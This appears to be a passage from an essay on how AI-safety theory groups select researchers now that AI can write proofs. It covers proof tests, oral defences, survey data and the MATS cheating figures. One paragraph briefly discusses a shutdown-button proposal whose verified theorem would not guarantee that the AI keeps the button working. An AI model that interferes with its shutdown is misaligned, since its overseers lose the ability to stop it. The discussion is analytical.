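The work that PIBBSS now advertises most prominently is also mathematical. In a funding request, PIBBSS points to a 2024 paper by Adam Shai and colleagues on how language models represent uncertainty. The paper uses a machine that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would keep a running set of probabilities for which state the machine is in. Shai and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next symbol, and found that they could read those probabilities, and their geometric arrangement, from its internal activity.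 The idea came from computational mechanics, a part of physics that few alignment researchers had looked at. Another PIBBSS output, a paper on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, needed no such mathematics, but it contributes to governance.

The belief-state result is an example of what advocates of variety should hope for. It came from bringing in a different kind of mathematics, and requiring applicants to prove theorems in learning theory might have excluded it.

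In 2026 the organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), seeks neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists for its PIBBSS fellowship, and also offers two-year postdoctoral posts in the mathematics of AI safety with the Fields Institute in Toronto. It invited applications for another cohort, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and says that past fellows have gone on to Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. It runs a further fellowship with Iliad, whose introductory course in London selects people for "technical excellence" in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, according to Iliad's announcement. Although the PIBBSS fellowship recruits from many fields, one part of it is very selective because it applies Kosoy's strict rule about original theorems.

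### When a group may want similar people

Kosoy's team has two members, and a third who couldn't read their proofs wouldn't help them. A small group with a settled agenda gains a lot from people who share a vocabulary and can take over one another's work. In MATS's 2024 interviews, most organisations wanted more Iterators and few wanted Connectors. One interviewee, asked whether the organisation could use another person with big ideas, said there were many "idea guys" around "who don't actually have very good ideas". Some managers at growing organisations had also noticed that people with a strong vision were often worse at compromising.

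These interviews covered technical safety in general, and the authors see few openings for theory that isn't grounded in experiments, so theory groups may want a different mix. A reader raised the deeper doubt that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like "asking a company how many CEOs they want". Founders who are happy with their own direction will say they need help pursuing it. In the same discussion, one of the authors argued that five Iterators, a good manager and a Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators. That was an opinion too, but it shows that the authors didn't read the answers as a case for hiring one type.

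Demand has since begun to shift towards Connectors. Most of the technical organisations in Teichman's later interviews expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine execution.

A uniform group does less harm if other groups are different. Even if ARC were full of mathematicians and Dovetail full of agent theorists, the field as a whole might still be varied enough. This is partly true. MATS's theory track now includes agent foundations, statistical physics, computer-checkable correctness proofs, and the moral status of AI systems. Its stream on belief-state geometry is open to people with a doctorate in any field, and Richard Ngo lists no required qualifications.

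But if everyone enters the field by the same route, groups differ less than their agendas do. Applicants to all these streams go through the same central review. Funders of independent researchers told MATS in 2024 that they preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative ones. Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey didn't think current research covered the range of plausible approaches. Variety across the field is a good reply to critics of any single group, provided someone funds groups that work outside the established directions.

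The most practical reply is that mentors have little time. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Teichman's interviewees said each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality suffered, so they hired people who needed little help.

Demski's rule shows how much interview time a gate saves. Suppose a mentor has 20 hours for half-hour interviews, enough to meet 40 people. If the mentor draws them at random from all 1,000 applicants, about six will be strong. With a minimum of 0.5 for mathematics, about 12 will be strong, and with a minimum of 0.8, about 18. A mentor who also wants a diverse group still has only 20 hours, and the high gate triples the number of strong candidates they meet in that time.

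The low gate achieves half of that improvement without rejecting any strong candidates. But it leaves more of the selection to the interviews, and half an hour may not be enough. Most of the people MATS spoke to in 2024 thought that identifying a good Connector required long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026, tried to get around the shortage by having its 30 participants teach one another. They used an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with each other. Demski, Kosoy and Ngo were among the mentors, but most of the learning happened between participants. Asked whether they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they enjoyed it but little about their research. Most had a scientific or technical background. Some wanted to work in governance or public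 communication, which the organisers at first considered a flaw in a theory seminar. The organisers changed their minds after those participants reported that the seminar had helped them more than events about governance. They didn't measure whether having those participants there also helped the theorists.

A seminar like this gives several experts a month to watch how somebody thinks, which suits a group that can't judge philosophical skill from an application form. If a group that can't run one dropped its mathematics test, and had hundreds of applicants and no time, it would most likely ask friends to recommend people. That would probably make the group more uniform than a proof test with a low pass mark would, because people who know nobody in the group can still pass a test.

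## Testing theorists when AI can write the proofs

A proof test gives an unknown applicant a fair chance only if the group can tell that the applicant worked out the proofs. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the hardest problems AI could solve were ones a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. AI could therefore already solve the problems on most take-home tests.

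On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration in which he and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They said its abilities had improved dramatically within a few months.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years, follows directly. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that members of the Lean community compiled the proof independently and that it passed. A month earlier, Tao had guessed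 that people and AI would do this together in about 2050.

### What an unsupervised test now measures

An applicant to a theory group can paste a take-home problem into a good AI model and usually get a correct proof within minutes, so the marker learns little about the applicant's own mathematical ability. Banning AI makes this worse in one respect, because it puts applicants who obey the ban at a disadvantage to those who don't.

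Universities faced this problem earlier. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of research on assessment, describes a compulsory undergraduate course with a take-home exam that allowed AI. Between 2021 and 2024, 2 to 6 per cent of students failed each year. In 2025 the course switched to a supervised exam with the same content and the same examiner, and 18.4 per cent failed. Few students failed the take-home exam in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the whole gap, and books, friends and extra time must account for some of it. The researchers who made the comparison also warn that other things changed with the format.

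The nearest evidence from alignment is MATS's 2026 test of research judgement for applicants to experimental streams. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI. The flagged applicants had a mean score of 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the 55 applicants in the top tier. If MATS had missed all 24 and put them in that tier, they would have made up 30 per cent of it. Streams still ranked three of them, compared with nearly half of the top tier. Nobody knows how many other applicants used AI undetected.

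The MATS figures suggest that theory groups can't solve the problem of AI-written answers by testing judgement instead of proofs. The flagged applicants did as well as the best of the others on a test designed to measure research taste. The marking may have rewarded fluent writing more than good judgement, but a theory group that writes its own judgement test could easily make the same mistake.

AI also makes marking slower. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers posted online over two months in 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, and all but one were nonsense. Spotting nonsense used to take him about ten seconds, but now it took a few minutes, and he had to read to the middle of the worst paper because it looked reasonable. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will probably be harder to spot.

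### Supervision, oral defence and open use of AI

The obvious fix is to have applicants write proofs on paper in an office, where someone can watch them. The old kind of test then works as well as before, but it keeps its old faults. It also adds travel costs, which fall hardest on applicants from far away unless the group pays.

Supervising exams by video is cheaper but makes cheating easier. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes oral exams that students took at home with an AI examiner. The paper acknowledges that a second AI could feed a student answers through a headset, and that if the student repeated them naturally, neither the transcript nor the video would reveal the cheating. It claims only that cheating this way takes more effort than cheating on unsupervised written work.

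In an oral defence, applicants write the proof at home, with or without AI, and then have to explain it. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes a pilot in which an instructor kept a take-home critique of a research paper but made students answer questions about it afterwards. The instructor thought this ensured that students had understood both the paper and the critique they submitted, whether or not they wrote it themselves. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible that the questions would help.

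The hard part is asking questions that students can't answer with a memorised explanation. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests some good ones. After a definition, examiners can ask what goes wrong without one of its conditions. After a proof, they can ask for the main idea and where the argument uses each hypothesis, or present a failed argument and ask the student to repair it.

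For example, one correct answer to the last part of the earlier two-layer problem is that the colleague's error tends to zero if the largest weight does. AI can supply the proof, so in the interview the group could ask what happens if one weight stays at about 0.7 while the others shrink.

Whether the error disappears depends on the signs of the small weights. Suppose they are equal in size, half of them positive and half negative. Their combined contribution then roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, the one large weight still skews the total, and an error of about 0.014 remains however wide the layer gets. If the small weights are all positive, they push the second unit's input so far above zero that the unit almost always leaves it unchanged, and the error disappears. So the condition in the proof is sufficient but not necessary. Nobody needs to calculate 0.014 on the spot, but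 someone who understood the proof should see both cases with a hint or two, while someone who merely handed it in probably won't.

A group can also allow AI and give most of the marks for the applicant's choice of question. This resembles the current job and removes the advantage of breaking the rules, but it favours applicants who can afford better models. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, and DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of them spend $200 a month on the top ChatGPT subscription. A group that allows AI should give every applicant access to the same model.

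Candidates who use AI are also likely to give similar answers. One of the survey's respondents found AI's endless suggestions helpful but had missed a few obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". A marker could run the task through several models beforehand and give high marks only to answers that go beyond what the models suggest.

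A ten-week paid trial avoids most of these problems, because it is hard to fake understanding at a whiteboard for that long, but no group can offer one to hundreds of people.

### What theory groups have changed

No theory group appears to have announced a supervised proof exam or a formal oral defence in response to AI. ARC set three hours of take-home puzzles in 2023 and now hires mostly through visits, but visits were already part of its process, and it hasn't attributed any change to AI. The two-hour interview followed by a day on site, described in ARC's *Early 2022 hiring round*, would be a much more reliable test today than the later puzzles.

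Resolution screens applicants for its philosophy researcher roles with a CV and cover letter, a short interview, and a paid, timed work test. It may then hold further conversations before checking references. The time limit does little to stop applicants from using a model that answers in seconds. The later conversations matter more because Resolution can use them to ask applicants about their answers.

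Groups that rely on past research have a problem too. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, write that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that mathematics departments should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examination and collaborative work. One respondent to the survey of early-career mathematicians admits that a couple of their papers are essentially write-ups of proofs AI discovered. The respondent is "not proud of them", although they are good for the respondent's CV.

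AI-written proofs undermine Vanessa Kosoy's rule as much as they undermine take-home tests. A new preprint with a non-trivial original theorem used to be strong evidence that its author could prove things unaided, but is now weak evidence. Theorems from before 2026 are still informative, but relying on them would favour older applicants more each year. Kosoy could keep the rule and ask applicants to defend one of their theorems in person, which would take about an hour per applicant.

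### If proofs become cheap

All of these remedies assume that a theory group still needs people who can prove things. If a model can prove or refute any clearly stated claim, a group's progress depends mainly on coming up with claims worth proving. Resolution holds that research also takes judgement about which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In 2026, its founders thought models had much less of this judgement than the best human researchers.

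ARC's first formal claim about estimating a network's output was nearly empty, because the answer itself could serve as the "explanation". An AI model could have proved the claim at once, but the proof would not have made anyone safer. Someone had to notice the flaw and think of a way to repair it.

Economics and physics have the same difficulty. It is hard to name many precisely stated mathematical problems whose solution would excite an economist, because most of the work is in turning an economic question into such a problem. Alignment theory has probably done less of that work than either field.

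AI help with proofs could greatly change who is selected. Under Demski's rule, Ben (4 for philosophy, 5 for mathematics) narrowly beat Ana (9 and 2). If AI raised both their effective mathematics scores to 7, Ana would lead by 63 to 28.

CORAL might have to change the most, because the open formal problems in Kosoy's agenda are the kind that AI is most likely to solve. Her next recruit may instead need to pose new problems and judge the results.

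AI-written proofs also make conceptual work easier. A researcher with a tentative definition can ask a model to derive its consequences and find out the same afternoon that the definition is empty or contradictory. In ARC's case, anyone who read the model's proof would have seen the flaw. A philosopher who once needed a mathematical colleague for this could now do much of it without one.

One reason to be careful about recruiting philosophers on the strength of this argument is that AI may also learn to choose and formalise problems. A survey respondent who now spends more time formulating problems thinks AI could be better at this too within about a year. In an online discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant announced a public collection of open problems in AI safety, for which Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages. It is too early to know whether the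 problems are any good. Most of AI's famous results so far are solutions to problems people had already stated, in fields with well-developed tools. Alignment may need new concepts, or it may only need someone to pick simple models that keep the important features of real ones. AI seems more likely to manage the second soon.

The other reason is that AI may not raise Ana's effective score to 7. It can write proofs for her, but she also has to know whether the formal statement it proved is the one she had in mind.

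### Understanding what AI has proved

In the declaration that Tao published, the Fields medallists say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also point out that years of training have taught people to ask new questions as well as to produce answers. If mathematicians learn to choose good problems by struggling with proofs, a group can't simply hire the people who choose well and leave the proving to AI, because a generation later there may be fewer such people to hire.

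Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks what counts as understanding changes over time. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, and doesn't see this as a defect.

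The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is an extreme test of his view. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and by late November people had not yet worked out how it works. But a computer has checked every step from the definitions to the conclusion, so a reader can know that the theorem is true by checking only that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should.

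Alignment theorists may need less understanding than pure mathematicians want, because their goal is a safe system rather than insight for its own sake. But they still need to understand what a theorem states. For example, one proposal gives an AI a bonus when somebody presses its shutdown button. A computer could correctly confirm a proof that this AI gains nothing by interfering with the button. But the theorem doesn't cover whether the AI will keep the button working, and checking the proof wouldn't reveal that flaw.

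Some mathematicians check more than the statement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer tries to break AI-generated arguments, traces their sources and rewrites them in his own words. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, uses AI for routine work and checks its output independently. Tao expects bottlenecks in verifying, explaining and absorbing new results.

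People may also lose the ability to check proofs if they never practise proving. One respondent in the survey of early-career mathematicians sometimes asks AI to break down an argument step by step, and finds that "it gets harder next time I try to do it". *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites a randomised trial that gives this worry some support. Some students used ChatGPT as a study aid and others used traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right and the others got 68.5 per cent. However, only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and it measured how well they remembered course material rather than whether they could check a proof.

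This supports requiring mathematical maturity more than it supports requiring research-level ability. A theorist has to read a formal statement closely enough to see what it leaves out, and most people can't do that without having written many proofs, though they don't need to have proved anything new. The MATS listing for ARC's stream treats mathematical maturity as essential and the ability to work without a formal problem statement as preferred. If models keep improving, there is a good case for making both essential.

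### New jobs and new applicants

Theory groups have started to plan for automated research. The Alignment Research Center is "tentatively accepting expressions of interest" from automation engineers, who would use AI to automate its research. It has no concrete timeline for hiring one or for deciding whether to.

Resolution has gone much further. It explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. It plans to spend the grant on both researchers and AI, and is hiring theorists, experimenters and engineers. So even a group that is betting on automation expects to need more people who understand theory.

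Resolution's new agent foundations team includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the chance to speed up their research with AI was one reason for joining, but that it isn't clear how much this will help. The team will recruit experienced researchers first and plans to take interns and junior researchers later.

There may be plenty of mathematicians to choose from. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, from nearly 60 institutions. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the figure could well be higher now.

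The authors call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to respond. The multiple-choice questions didn't ask where people would go instead. In the published comments, one respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only "if I become sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and if they thought they could make a difference. Several others considered the danger to humanity far more important than anything AI might do to mathematics.

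The evidence on whether more mathematicians are applying to alignment groups is anecdotal and mixed. The mathematician who began the discussion in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reported that top researchers were leaving for OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. Another participant, who was leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety, said that Resolution's learning theory team had received so many applications that it stopped taking them. That suggests strong interest, but Resolution is also new, well funded and pays far more than most universities. No theory group seems to have published how many of its applicants are mathematicians and how that number has changed.

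If mathematicians arrive in large numbers, a mathematics test will become less useful for choosing among applicants, even if it is perfectly supervised. Suppose 500 of them join the 1,000 imaginary applicants from the discussion of Demski's rule. All 500 score at least 0.8 for mathematics, and their philosophy scores vary as much as everyone else's. The number of applicants who meet a minimum of 0.8 for mathematics rises from 200 to 700. The share of strong candidates among them is still 44 per cent, but a mentor with time for 40 interviews now has to choose from 700 people with similar mathematics scores. Adding a minimum of 0.625 for philosophy would leave about 262 people, all of them strong, but would reject 47 other strong candidates. Nobody has a test of philosophical skill that works nearly that well, and after MATS's experience with its test of research judgement, a group would be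 unwise to let applicants take one at home.
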